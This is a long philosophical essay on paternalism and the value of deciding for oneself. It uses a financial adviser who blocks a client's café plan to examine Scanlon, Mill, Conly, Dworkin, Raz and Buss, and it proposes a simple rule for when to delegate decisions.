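Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that reducing someone's agency may devalue her interests "relative to" another party's. They return to this concern under the heading of exogeneity, objecting to influence that advances outside interests over those of the person influenced. Their example is a third party who manipulates a social media site's recommender system to push users towards a candidate who doesn't represent their interests. On this account, influence can be objectionable even if the influencer doesn't benefit and the influenced person isn't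 harmed, because it puts other interests ahead of hers.

This fits the adviser who wants the fee. It is harder to apply to an adviser whose only reason for refusing to sign is Nadia's own good, because no one else's interests seem to be involved.

### The works behind the charge

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite Joel Rudinow's article "Manipulation" (1978) and Fahmy's "Love, Respect, and Interfering with Others" (2011) for the claim about devalued interests. They cite Rudinow again, an article by Benn and Lazar on automated influence, and Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the contrast between a person's own interests and outside ones.

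Rudinow first defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness. He then drops pressure as a separate item, because he thinks it is manipulative only when it is aimed at a weakness that is supposed to make the person unable to resist. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes Rudinow's manipulator as manoeuvring someone into a situation with very few options. Neither description mentions who gains, so an adviser who hides the encouraging figures from Nadia manipulates her by Rudinow's definition, whether out of greed or kindness.

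The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that harm to the victim can't be the only thing wrong with manipulation. If it were, manipulating people for their own benefit could never be even pro tanto wrong, which most people find implausible. In one of the entry's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into staying away. This serves her welfare and her own earlier decision, yet it seems he should have preferred an honest way of helping if there had been one. The case is good evidence that benefiting someone doesn't answer every complaint about how they were treated, but it may show only that manipulative methods are objectionable in themselves.

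In her later chapter, *Kantian Perspectives*, Fahmy adds that a paternalist can use someone merely as a means without any selfish motive. In her view, selfishness is not what makes using people this way wrong, though it is easy to think so because those who do it usually have selfish purposes.

These works support an objection about how the influencer treats someone more strongly than one about whose interests are better served. The phrase "relative to another party's" therefore needs some interpretation to cover benevolent interference.

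### Trading someone's welfare and ignoring her say

Suppose the adviser, to earn a commission, talks Nadia into a fund that will leave her 5,000 poorer than an ordinary savings account would. Sacrificing Nadia's welfare for personal gain is exploitation on any ordinary understanding, and hardly anyone would defend it.

Now suppose the adviser earns nothing, correctly expects the café to fail, and blocks the transfer because Nadia will be better off. Nobody has traded her welfare for anything, so the block doesn't violate a principle against such trades. If the adviser has undervalued any of her interests, it must be one other than the welfare she gains, most obviously her interest in deciding for herself. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), which models what it takes for AI systems to assist people, likewise treats exploitation and unjustified paternalism as separate moral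 failures.

Suppose Nadia wants a café, her adviser wants her to be safe, and the adviser's wish prevails. If the adviser wants Nadia's life to go well, fulfilling that wish mainly benefits Nadia, so it doesn't put the adviser's interests ahead of hers. Otherwise, every kind act would be self-serving. A nurse who sits up all night with a patient wants the patient to recover, and it would be perverse to say that she puts her own interest first.

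The charge against a benevolent adviser must therefore be that the adviser gave Nadia's interest in deciding too little weight beside her other interests. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues may have something like this in mind when they apply their framework to products built on language models and give "adversely paternalistic choices" in design as an example of the problem of outside interests. The example makes sense if a person can have an interest in making a choice as well as in its results.

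### Scanlon's three reasons to value a choice

Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, makes this interest more specific. He starts from the idea that it is often good for a person when what happens depends on how she responds to a set of alternatives under the right conditions. He describes three kinds of value that such a choice can have, though they may overlap and there may be others.

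The most obvious value of having a choice is predictive. A diner who orders from the menu is more likely to get a meal she enjoys, because her choice is good evidence of what she will like. This value depends on the conditions and the alternatives. Her choice is worse evidence if she is drunk, and a friend who knows the cuisine might order better. Nadia's choice has less predictive value if she wants the café to pay for her retirement, because she is wrong about its prospects.

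Choices also have demonstrative value, the value of having an outcome reflect the person who chose it. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself because it then shows his feelings and his knowledge of her, although she would choose something she liked better. He also wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student could do it better. He feels this more strongly about where to work and how to live. Demonstrative value can also be negative. If a friend and a stranger applied for the same job, he might prefer that someone else choose between them, so that the result wouldn't reflect how he balanced merit against loyalty.

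Symbolic value concerns a person's standing. Where people normally decide something for themselves unless they are incompetent, losing the decision marks someone as below the expected standard. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if he ends up with a worse meal, to avoid publicly admitting how little he knows about food and wine.

Blocking the transfer removes little predictive value if the café would defeat Nadia's own aims, but it may remove a lot of demonstrative value, since a café would reflect her taste, her recipes and her idea of a good working day. Steering leaves her with a choice but undermines what makes it worth having, because her response to doctored figures is poor evidence of what she would want if she knew the rest, and the decision to keep her savings reflects the adviser's judgement more than hers. When she asks the adviser to decide, she is like the diner who hands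 the menu to a knowledgeable friend.

Scanlon uses the three values to explain when legal paternalism is likely to seem justified. He gives four conditions:

1. People who make the choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
2. The circumstances make their choosing a poor safeguard against that loss.
3. They lose very little demonstrative value if the law takes the choice away.
4. The tendency to choose wrongly is widespread, so the law doesn't treat any particular group as inferior.

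Scanlon considers seat belts an easy case. He thinks losing an unconstrained choice about wearing one is trivial, and he would rather have the "constrained" choice, with its fine or buzzer, though he recognises that other people feel the loss keenly. A rule against opening risky cafés would meet the conditions much less well. Losing one's savings is serious, and optimism about new businesses may be common enough to meet the fourth condition, but the rule clearly fails the third for anyone who has dreamed of running a café.

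### An adviser who also earns a fee

Real advisers often have more than one motive. Suppose the adviser earns a fee of 800 a year from Nadia's savings and correctly expects the café to fail, and Nadia will be better off without it even after paying the fee. Whether the fee gives her a further complaint depends on how it influenced the adviser's refusal.

The payment may not have influenced the adviser's refusal. If the adviser would have refused anyway, Nadia has the same complaint she would have against an unpaid adviser. She also has a reason to distrust the forecast, because people easily convince themselves of things they profit from believing, but that alone doesn't mean the adviser wronged her.

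The fee may instead have tipped the decision. Suppose the adviser gives Nadia's interest in deciding a weight of 8 in favour of signing, and the protection of her savings a weight of 6 against. Without the fee, the adviser would sign. The fee adds 3 to the case for refusing, bringing it to 9, so the adviser refuses. Although Nadia's welfare has gone up, the adviser has put a private gain ahead of her interests by sacrificing her say over her savings for the fee. So when a person benefits overall, even the charge that someone exploited her may depend on her interest in deciding.

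An adviser's professional duty to ignore the fee explains why the 3 should never have been counted. But breaching that duty isn't the whole wrong, and the duty doesn't make the interest in deciding redundant, because people impose such duties on advisers partly to protect clients' control over their own affairs. The fee also weakens the adviser's excuse. Fox allows paternalists a partial excuse because they act from care, but care alone would have led this adviser to sign.

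An outside motive doesn't always devalue anyone's interests. Suppose the adviser wants only the fee, but earns it by telling Nadia honestly and fully about the café's prospects, and she changes her mind. The adviser's motive is unattractive, and would be dangerous if the café were a good idea, but here the adviser hasn't sacrificed her welfare or her say in the decision.

### An adviser who misjudges what Nadia wants

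In another version of the case, there is no fee, and the adviser cares a great deal about Nadia but misunderstands her. The adviser assumes she wants the café for retirement income, but she wants to run one for two years and is content to lose the money. The adviser refuses to sign, proud to have saved her pension.

Nobody has gained at Nadia's expense, and the adviser gave great weight to what seemed to be her interests, but protected the wrong ones. On a desire theory of welfare, she may well be worse off, so blocking her choice may not even have served her own good. Her choice was also a better predictor of her welfare than the adviser realised, because she is a good judge of whether she wants to spend two years running a café, even though she is a poor judge of whether it will make money.

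Scanlon thinks cases like this explain much of the bitterness about paternalism. The people whom a law restrains may not regard their choice as a mistake, and may attach demonstrative value to it. They then resent being branded as less than fully competent when they merely value different things from the majority. Fahmy adds that even a paternalist who wants only to serve another person's ends has to work out what they are. That includes telling her ultimate ends from things she wants only as means, which the adviser has failed to do.

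Such a mistake doesn't always show that the adviser undervalued Nadia's interests. If she had told the adviser that the café was her pension plan, the error would be innocent, but it is different if the adviser never asked. Scanlon distinguishes the value a choice has for a particular person, given her own values and her skill at choosing, from its "normalized" value, a rough estimate for people in general. Legislators have to rely on normalized values because they can't know every citizen, but Nadia's adviser could ask her. An adviser who doesn't ask treats her view of her own life as unnecessary information.

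### Whether this is a separate objection

A sceptic could say that this whole argument restates others. Predictive value is about getting what one wants, which most people would count as welfare. Symbolic value is about standing, which falls under the complaint that paternalists insult people's competence. *Gruesome Freedom* similarly argues that the idea of freedom as non-interference combines a concern for having many options with a concern for other people's respect. If the interest in deciding divides in the same way, "devaluing her interests" just means making her worse off or showing her disrespect.

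Demonstrative value doesn't fit this division so easily. Suppose Nadia does open her café, and her sister, who admires Nadia's taste, fits it out as a surprise in exactly the style Nadia would have chosen. Nadia gets the room she wanted, but it doesn't come from her own choices, and she might reasonably be a little sad about that.

The sceptic can reply that her sadness, or her frustrated wish to do it herself, is just a loss of welfare, which other gains could outweigh. Scanlon disagrees, holding that the demand to make outcomes depend on people's choices is "quite independent" of the demand to promote their welfare, and that the two often conflict. He argues from his contractualism, a theory on which an act is right if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would require or allow it. People can reasonably insist on shaping their lives through choices made under decent conditions,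 without having to show that each choice will make them better off.

Scanlon acknowledges that if having a choice is one good among others, it is still unclear why other people shouldn't sacrifice it for more security or efficiency. He replies that its value isn't purely instrumental, and that people would reasonably rank some choices very highly when judging institutions. He also suggests that choice looks more decisive than it is because it comes last, after fair conditions are in place. These replies justify giving the interest in deciding substantial weight of its own, but they don't show that the good a benevolent adviser could do would never outweigh it.

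Another problem is who sets the weight. London and Heidari point out that representing a person's well-being as a single utility function assumes that every part of her life fits on one scale, which they consider morally contentious. An adviser who adds up Nadia's savings and her say and concludes that she is better off has already decided how much her say is worth to her. She might accept the forecast about the café and dispute only that weight. This is her best complaint against a purely benevolent adviser, but it comes back to her right to decide, because it is about who may do the weighing.

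The adviser whose fee tipped the balance, by contrast, may not doubt Nadia's competence and leaves her better off, but lets 800 a year outweigh an interest of hers that would otherwise have prevailed. One could call this disrespect in a broad sense, but it is disrespectful because the adviser gave her interest too little weight against a private gain. So in this case, saying that the adviser devalued her interests explains why the act was disrespectful rather than restating that it was.

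## The view that agency is mainly a means

When Nadia asks her adviser to decide about the café, she gives up her say over her savings, but few people would think she has lost anything precious. People routinely give up control in similar ways when they follow a satnav, take the pills a doctor prescribes or let an employer pick their pension fund. One explanation is that agency is mainly a means to getting what we want. People usually get more of what they want when they decide for themselves, so they keep control where that is true and give it up where it isn't.

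Someone who holds this view can accept that deciding for oneself has some value of its own, as long as that value is usually small compared with what else is at stake. On this view, reducing Nadia's agency for her own good is a mistake if it leaves her worse off, as it often would. If it doesn't, it is hard to object to.

### Mill's claim that people know their own good best

Mill makes the classic instrumental case against paternalism in *On Liberty*, and Dworkin's 1971 essay collects its main claims. Mill argues that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that she cares most about her own well-being. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong about her. He concludes that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong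 place.

These claims are comparative. A woman may be a poor judge of men and still choose a better husband than a committee would. Evidence that people choose badly therefore doesn't refute Mill unless somebody else would choose better. In "Applications", the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill adds that a voluntary choice is itself evidence that the person finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable.

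Mill's argument is weaker against Nadia's adviser than against a legislature. Nadia knows best whether she would enjoy getting up at five to bake, but the adviser has a better idea of how many cafés close within two years. The adviser has also seen her accounts and the lease, so isn't applying a general presumption to a stranger.

The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected that nobody had proved most adults know their interests so well and pursue them so steadily that compulsion could never help them. Mill himself recognised large exceptions. Some people, such as young children, can't judge for themselves. Those who most need education often want it least and couldn't pick out good teaching if they did want it. And people who bind themselves for life usually do so before they have experienced what they are agreeing to.

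Where people don't know best, the instrumental argument offers no objection to a helper who does know best and can be trusted. This is why Dworkin thinks it supports only a presumption against interference, whereas Mill wanted an absolute ban. A defender of the ban might say that officials should never interfere because they can't tell when interference helps and when it harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this would follow for someone who judges rules by their results, if officials really can't tell. But this argument depends on officials' ignorance, which better information could change.

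### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues that people's reasoning often defeats their own goals and that the law should sometimes stop them from acting on it. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions and personal debt, and make people save more. The autonomy she argues against is a right to make one's own choices about things like one's body and possessions. She thinks this right isn't worth what people lose by exercising it.

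Conly's first example is a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. Almost anyone would grab his arm, even if he had heard the warning and refused to believe it. Her second example is prescription medicine. Adults could research drugs for themselves, but the law requires them to see a doctor first, because most people can't properly assess the facts even after reading them. She thinks that in many other situations, too, people do themselves grave harm only because of an error in thinking.

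Smokers seem different because they have read the warnings, but Conly answers that being informed is a matter of degree, and that people mostly "sort of know" the relevant facts. A motorcyclist may be able to quote the accident figures without ever picturing life with a brain injury. She finds the same vagueness in the lines that other writers draw between voluntary and involuntary choices, or competent and incompetent people, and concludes that only weighing paternalism's benefits against its drawbacks can settle where it should stop. That conclusion is too hasty, because a distinction can be vague in borderline cases and still hold in clear ones. A smoker who nursed a parent through lung cancer understands the risk in a way that the antifreeze drinker doesn't. Conly's point is stronger for the many people in between.

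Conly also argues that gentler methods don't work well enough. Public education hasn't stopped people from taking up smoking, and despite high prices, about 20 percent of American adults still smoked when she wrote. By 2022 the figure had fallen to about 12 percent without a ban, so gentler methods achieved more than her argument suggested, though tens of millions of people still smoked. Her least favorite method is the nudge, a change in how options are presented that makes people more likely to choose well. She thinks nudges manipulate people and still leave the harmful options available.

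Conly and Mill largely agree about what taxes do, but they draw different conclusions. Mill wrote that a tax meant solely to make drink harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree, since every price rise is a prohibition for those who can't afford it. He inferred that such a tax is as hard to justify as a ban. Conly sees the same similarity but infers that anyone who accepts the tax should be open to the ban.

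Her cost-benefit test protects more freedom than her list of bans might suggest. She counts the resentment a law causes as a cost, so a law that would drive people crazy isn't worth having, however healthy it would make them. She would rather stop companies from producing cigarettes than punish people for smoking them. A law must also serve people's own goals, because she rejects the idea that governments should impose better ones. She also counts relief from unwanted decisions as a benefit. She wants to be healthy but doesn't want to study food additives, and she is glad to let someone else do it so that she can make decisions she cares about.

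Conly doesn't want the state to arrange marriages or keep people out of careers they have no talent for. She says nobody can predict well enough how such choices will turn out, and cites the studio that decided Fred Astaire couldn't act or sing and the twelve publishers who rejected J. K. Rowling. People may also be happy doing work they aren't especially good at, and being kept out of a dream job is a serious loss. If Nadia has always dreamed of running a café, these reasons favour letting her try. But if she only wants the café to fund her retirement, they hardly apply, and the adviser who blocks her is much like the person who grabs the antifreeze.

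Somebody still has to apply the test. Conly admits that legislators have biases too but thinks they judge better when they aren't the ones facing the temptation. That is plausible, but it doesn't make them good judges of how much a contented smoker enjoys smoking. Dworkin notes in his 1971 essay that only some of the people such a law restrains want to be restrained. He would therefore put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities, adapting a maxim from criminal law to say that it is better for ten men to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. He would also make the state use the least restrictive method that works, even at great expense, whereas Conly would weigh the expense against the liberty.

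In *Against autonomy*, a short summary of her book, Conly says it makes no sense that others may stop her from wrecking someone else's future but must let her wreck her own. An obvious difference is that the other person hasn't agreed to the risk. Whether that justifies treating the two cases differently depends on how much moral weight consent has.

### Why extra options can make people worse off

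Gerald Dworkin's essay "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982) challenges the common assumption that an extra option can't hurt because anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it. According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, this assumption can seem almost self-evident. If it is false, removing an option may benefit someone even if she would never have chosen it.

Comparing options takes time and effort, and some people pay to avoid it. Pomona College's *Schwartz on choice*, notes on Barry Schwartz's book *The Paradox of Choice*, mentions services that sell ready-made menus and shopping lists. Their customers could buy any food in the shop, but they pay so they don't have to think about most of it.

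A new option can also turn something that happens to a person into something she has decided. The Pomona College notes discuss Dworkin's example of parents who can now choose whether to have a child with Down's syndrome, because of prenatal tests and legal abortion. Before the tests existed, nobody could ask such parents to account for the birth. Now even declining the test is a decision, and relatives may hold them responsible for it. Other parents are glad of the test because it lets them prepare. The example shows that the option is a burden for some people, but not that all parents would be better off if nobody had it.

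Some options expose people to pressure. Dworkin noted in 1971 that this is a good reason to ban duelling, because where it is legal, men may have to duel to prove their courage even if they would rather not. Nadia might face similar pressure from a brother who keeps asking for loans. If her savings are in an account she can't touch for five years, she can tell him so, and he will have to stop asking. Having fewer options makes it easier for her to do what she wants.

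Dworkin applied his argument to John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. According to the Pomona College notes, Dworkin objected that these people can't know that the citizens they represent want the most extensive liberty, since most citizens want the law to restrict such things as drug use and pollution. Drug laws are a better example here than pollution laws, at least for voters who fear what they would do themselves, because people who want to restrict pollution mainly want to restrain their neighbours.

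*Do we have too much choice* lists Dworkin and Raz among the writers who hold, or seem to assume, that more choice stops being an important goal at roughly the level that well-off people in rich liberal countries now have. Such writers typically say that extra choice beyond that level improves neither well-being nor autonomy. But someone who has too many options may still badly want to keep a particular one. Nadia, for example, could be glad to see nine-tenths of the breakfast cereals in her supermarket go and still be miserable about losing the café.

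### Buss on influence that people would accept

People also tolerate much influence that leaves them with less control than they think they have. In "Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons" (2005), Sarah Buss argues that when manipulating or deceiving someone is wrong, the reason has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators don't take away their victims' ability to choose, and usually rely on them to make the choice themselves. Second, autonomous people wouldn't rationally reject all such influence, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her best-known example is romantic love. Someone who wears flattering clothes, laughs at a feeble joke and waits a day before calling back is managing another person's feelings, and many people would find courtship rather bleak without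 any of this.

Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out the first part as follows:

1. A choice is autonomous if the person who makes it thinks his situation justifies it.
2. Deception doesn't stop people from making choices of this kind.
3. So deception doesn't undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

If this is right, an adviser who hides the encouraging figures leaves Nadia's autonomy intact, because she keeps her savings for what seem to her good reasons. Martin and Strudler reject the first premise. They imagine scientists who have secretly put a man's brain in a vat and feed it experiences of ordinary life. Every morning he chooses pancakes for breakfast and sees the choice as justified, though there are no pancakes. It is hard to believe he is choosing autonomously. They propose that the more deeply a person is mistaken about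 the facts, the less her choice expresses her autonomy, unless the mistake is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. On their account, Columbus headed for India on the best evidence he had, knowing he might be wrong, so his mistake didn't make his choice less autonomous. Nadia would be making the same kind of gamble if she opened the café after seeing all the figures, but she isn't making one when she gives it up because her adviser has hidden half of them.

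They also think that deceivers take advantage of trust. In Søren Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, Johannes deceives Cordelia about his love and his plans until she falls for him, and then abandons her. Because she trusts him, she accepts what he tells her without checking, which gives him some control over her decision. The analysis fits a financial adviser even better than a lover, since people hire advisers partly so that they don't have to check everything.

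The part of Buss's argument about what people would accept is stronger. Martin and Strudler agree with her that seduction is sometimes morally fine, even when it involves deception. But if people would agree to the games of courtship, a defender of autonomy can say that this is why those games are harmless. Buss's argument is about what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong, and she doesn't claim that it never is. Her argument may show that losing control is a smaller part of Nadia's complaint than Nadia thinks, but the adviser would still need some other reason to believe that steering her is acceptable.

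### Recipes, curricula, doctors and the mast

People accept less agency in everyday cases, such as the recipes and curricula that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention, but what they give up differs from case to case.

A cook who follows a recipe leaves it to someone else to work out how to make the dish. But she chose the dish, and she can add garlic or stop halfway. Her own reasoning also explains what she does, because she decided to follow a recipe she trusts. She has less agency over how much flour goes into the soufflé, but without the recipe she might not be able to make one at all.

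A student who follows a set curriculum gives up some choice of ends as well. She can't tell whether she needs logic until she has learned some, which is close to Mill's point about people who can't recognise the education they lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a philosophy department's logic requirement among its examples of policies that can be paternalist. The student enrolled voluntarily, but she may loathe the requirement and would drop it if the department let her.

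Patients often rely on judgements they have no way of checking. A woman who takes a blood-pressure pill may not know what it does to her arteries, and reading the leaflet won't give her a cardiologist's expertise. She can still reject her doctor's judgement by stopping the pill or finding another doctor.

Odysseus also gave up the veto when he had his men tie him to the mast. Dworkin says in his 1971 essay that the men may ignore Odysseus's later change of mind because it is the kind of change he wanted to guard against. Dworkin compares him to voters who tell their representatives to pass an unpopular measure. A voter may believe that a tax rise is needed to stop inflation and still resent her smaller pay cheque every month. Gamblers who ask casinos to turn them away do much the same as Odysseus.

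This is good evidence that people often care more about results than about control, but the sample is biased. People hand over decisions when they expect to gain a lot or don't much mind who decides, so looking only at those decisions will make agency seem less valuable than it is. A cook who follows a recipe exactly may still refuse to let anyone choose her friends.

### Raz's test of authority

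In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz holds that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other person would follow the reasons that already apply to her better by obeying the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. If Nadia has reason to protect her retirement, for example, an adviser passes this test only by helping her protect it, whatever else the adviser cares about.

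Raz also thinks that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons it covers. Deferring in this way can lead to better decisions, even though it can seem servile. Suppose Nadia makes the right investment 60 times in 100, and her adviser 75 times. If she follows the adviser only when she agrees, she makes the same decisions she would have made alone and is still right 60 times. To gain from the adviser's skill, she must sometimes do what she would otherwise have thought mistaken. Raz allows exceptions when a mistake is obvious without redoing the work. For example, if someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which contains a fraction, and gets a whole number, the total must be wrong.

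Raz limits the test to matters where it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. An adviser who is a better judge of café finances may have authority over whether the café would make money, but not over whether Nadia should spend two years running one. Raz therefore treats agency as a means in some parts of life and as more than that in others, and he doesn't say exactly where the boundary lies.

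Under Raz's test, a safety agency that knows more about solvents than a factory owner can have authority over how he stores them, even if he never agreed to it. This challenges the view that others may direct a person only with her consent. But the test seems too broad, because Nadia doesn't come under the command of every stranger who understands cafés better than she does. Stephen Darwall has objected on these lines that being a reliable guide doesn't give anyone the standing to demand obedience. And even if Nadia ought to follow her adviser, that doesn't show that the adviser may make her. Raz's test seems more convincing as an account of when it is reasonable to defer than of when others may insist on it.

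### Whether others may take what people may give

The cook, the student, the patient and Odysseus all chose to give up control. People may give up their agency, but it doesn't follow that others may take it from them, just as giving ten pounds to a charity doesn't entitle the charity to take money without asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any sensible view must distinguish between good done to people with their consent and good forced on them against their will.

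This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the recipe example to justify the adviser's block. It doesn't answer Conly's argument, because the antifreeze drinker in that example hasn't consented to anything. The reply also depends on being able to tell who has consented, and to what.

Most people who give up control never say so. A patient who rolls up her sleeve for an injection has plainly agreed to it, because she knows what is coming and could easily pull her arm away. Silence is harder to interpret when people may not have noticed there was anything to refuse. Many employers enrol workers in a pension automatically and let them opt out, which raises savings. If savings rise because workers never get round to opting out, their silence is poor evidence that they agree. But they can leave whenever they like, so the employer hasn't taken much control from them.

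Dworkin's 1971 essay extends the idea of consent to whole societies. People know they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or irrational, so he thinks they would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" by letting elected representatives restrict them in limited ways. These restrictions would cover choices that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and choices that people make under extreme pressure. He thinks rational people wouldn't agree to an absolute ban on suicide, for example, but might agree to an enforced waiting period. He contrasts requiring seat belts, which is a trivial restriction, with banning mountain climbing, which would deprive some people of an activity central to their idea of who they are.

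But nobody has actually agreed to these policies. If it would be rational for Nadia to buy travel insurance and she doesn't, the insurer can't bill her. Legislators should want to know what people would agree to, because it helps show whether a law is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that Nadia has accepted a law she opposes.

Later approval looks more promising because the person actually gives it. Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see the point of them. Adults sometimes approve in retrospect too. Martin and Strudler imagine a woman returning from military service in Iraq who wants to surprise her husband, so a friend makes up a story to get him to the airport. The husband is delighted, even though he was deceived. The friend could be almost certain of this in advance, and the lie interferes with nothing the husband cares about, except perhaps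 gardening that afternoon.

Suppose Nadia thanks her adviser five years after the block. Her gratitude is good evidence that the café would have been bad for her by her own standards, but it doesn't show that the adviser was entitled to refuse. If a man's car is stolen and he meets his future wife on the bus to work, he may be glad that the theft happened, but the thief still wronged him. The interference can also produce the approval. An adviser who steers Nadia well enough will probably earn her thanks, and a hypnotist could guarantee them. The adviser also has to act before knowing whether she will be grateful. A well-founded expectation of gratitude may make the refusal easier to forgive, but that doesn't make it permissible.

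The hardest case for the reply is a person who tries to give up all their future liberty at once. In *Applications*, Mill discusses someone who sells himself into slavery, a contract that he says would be void in most civilised countries. He argues that the reason for leaving people's voluntary acts alone is regard for their liberty, and that a man who sells himself gives up any further use of his. If the man then stays, that is no evidence that the arrangement suits him, since he can't leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

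If people's agency is theirs to give up, it isn't obvious why they may not give up all of it. Someone who values agency as a means can answer that people make mistakes and correct them mainly by changing their minds. A person who signs a slavery contract gives up that remedy before knowing what life as a slave is like. Mill made a similar argument about lifelong engagements in general, saying that people's judgement of their own interests deserves the usual deference only when it is based on experience and can still be corrected by it.

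Mill saw that his reasons apply well beyond slavery, but that daily life constantly requires people to limit their freedom. He suggested that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any contract that isn't about money. He cited Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring that they want to. Mill thought this too simple, because a spouse may have built a life on the promise and there may be children. He thought these facts create moral obligations but should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave.

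On this reasoning, Odysseus differs from the slave in two ways that matter. He is bound only until the ship has passed the Sirens, and the ropes serve his own plan to hear the song and get home. The slave never gets his agency back, and his master's plans replace his own.

Mill's example also gives less support to coercive paternalism than people sometimes suppose. A court that refuses to enforce a slavery contract doesn't stop anyone from working for the would-be master for as long as he likes. It only refuses to make him stay if he wants to leave. The adviser who refuses to sign, by contrast, stops Nadia from doing something that would leave her poorer but still able to run her own life. But if she later regretted asking the adviser to decide for her, Mill's reasoning would be a good argument for letting her take back the power to decide.

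### A rule for handing over decisions

If agency is mainly a means, it should be possible to say roughly when to give it up. Let p be Nadia's chance of success if she decides for herself and q her chance if a delegate decides. Let V be how much success is worth to her, and c the cost of delegating, including any skill she loses through lack of practice. Let a be the worth to her of making the decision herself, apart from how it turns out. Deciding for herself is then worth pV + a, and delegating is worth qV − c. So she should delegate when

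(q − p)V > c + a.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose p is 0.60, q is 0.75, V is 100 and c is 2. The delegate's better odds are then worth 15. If Nadia cares only about results, a is 0, and she should delegate because 15 is more than 2. If deciding for herself is worth 20, she should keep control because a + c is 22, which is more than 15. The two options are equally good when a is 13, and above that she should keep control.

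| Case | Gain from better odds, (q − p)V | Cost of delegating, c + a | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only results matter (a = 0) | 15 | 2 | Delegate |
| Deciding matters too (a = 20) | 15 | 22 | Keep control |
| Stakes double to 200, and a stays at 20 | 30 | 22 | Delegate |
| Stakes double to 200, and a doubles to 40 | 30 | 42 | Keep control |
| Stakes stay at 100 and a at 20, but Nadia's skill fades to p = 0.50 | 25 | 22 | Delegate |

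If the stakes rise while *a* stays fixed, people should hand over their most important decisions first. That makes sense for heart surgery but seems strange for marriage, probably because *a* rises with the stakes when people choose a spouse. Part of what makes the choice important is that it is one's own. This also helps explain why Conly is content to have someone else vet her food additives but does not endorse arranged marriages.

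The last row is more worrying. Someone who delegates for years may lose the skill that made it reasonable to keep control, and the rule then favours delegating even more, though each decision to delegate might have been sensible at the time. To avoid this, Nadia would have to include the effect on her later decisions in c from the start, which is difficult because the loss from any one decision is too small to notice.

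Much depends on how large a is in practice, which experimenters have tried to measure by offering people money to give up control. A strict instrumentalist would say that it is always 0. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* defends a view close to this with the example of a woman who has ruined her life through her own decisions. If asked whether she values anything in her life, she might answer that at least she caused the disaster herself. The article claims that this could only be taken as an ironic, self-pitying joke, and concludes that her autonomy as such has no value for her. But the joke would be just as bitter if her autonomy were worth 20 and she had lost 100. Her autonomy could have some value that is too small to console her, and a value that small could still decide a choice between options that are otherwise nearly equal.

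The rule also clarifies the dispute about consent. The loss in a may be smaller when Nadia hands over a decision than when someone takes it from her, because choosing a delegate is a way of running her life. Suppose she loses 5 by asking the adviser to decide and 20 if the adviser decides without asking. After the cost of 2, the adviser's better odds are worth 13. She should ask the adviser to decide, but she would be worse off if the adviser took over. So even someone who only weighs gains and losses can accept that people may give up control that others shouldn't take. But at stakes of 200, the net gain is 28, and taking over would leave her better off too. An opponent who still objects must appeal to a right that doesn't depend on whether she is better off overall.

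People may also apply the rule badly. If Nadia wrongly believes that her chance of success is 80 percent, she will see no reason to delegate to someone who succeeds only 75 percent of the time. Conly's evidence suggests that such mistakes are common, which gives the adviser some reason not to rely on Nadia's calculation. But the adviser knows no more about *a* than Nadia knows about the failure rate of cafés. The adviser can tell her the odds in a few minutes, whereas she may find it hard to explain what running a café would mean to her. When there is time to talk and she is willing to listen, this favours giving her the figures and letting her decide whether to delegate.

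## What people give up to keep control

A manager who won't let a skilled colleague write a report may think she would write it better, may distrust the colleague, or may want to do it herself. Only the last reason suggests that she values deciding for its own sake, and *a* stands for that value in the delegation rule. Her behaviour looks the same in all three cases, so experimenters measuring *a* have to rule out the other two reasons.

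### Putting a price on the right to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, did this with a two-part experiment. In the first part, participants play a game in pairs, each with a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to run a project and may pass that right to the agent. Whoever ends up with the right chooses one of two versions of the project and an "effort", a number that sets the percentage chance that the project succeeds. In most rounds the principal earns more from one version and the agent from the other. Higher effort costs more, and only the player with the right pays for it.

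A principal might keep the right only because she expects the agent to be lazy, so watching who delegates wouldn't reveal much. Instead, each principal names a minimum effort. The agent chooses an effort without knowing the minimum, and gets the right only if his effort meets it. The principal does best to name the effort at which she would be equally happy to keep the right or give it up. If she names a lower one, she may hand the project to an agent whose effort leaves her worse off than running it herself, and if she names a higher one, she may keep a project she would rather have handed over. Her best answer therefore doesn't depend on how much effort she expects from the agent.

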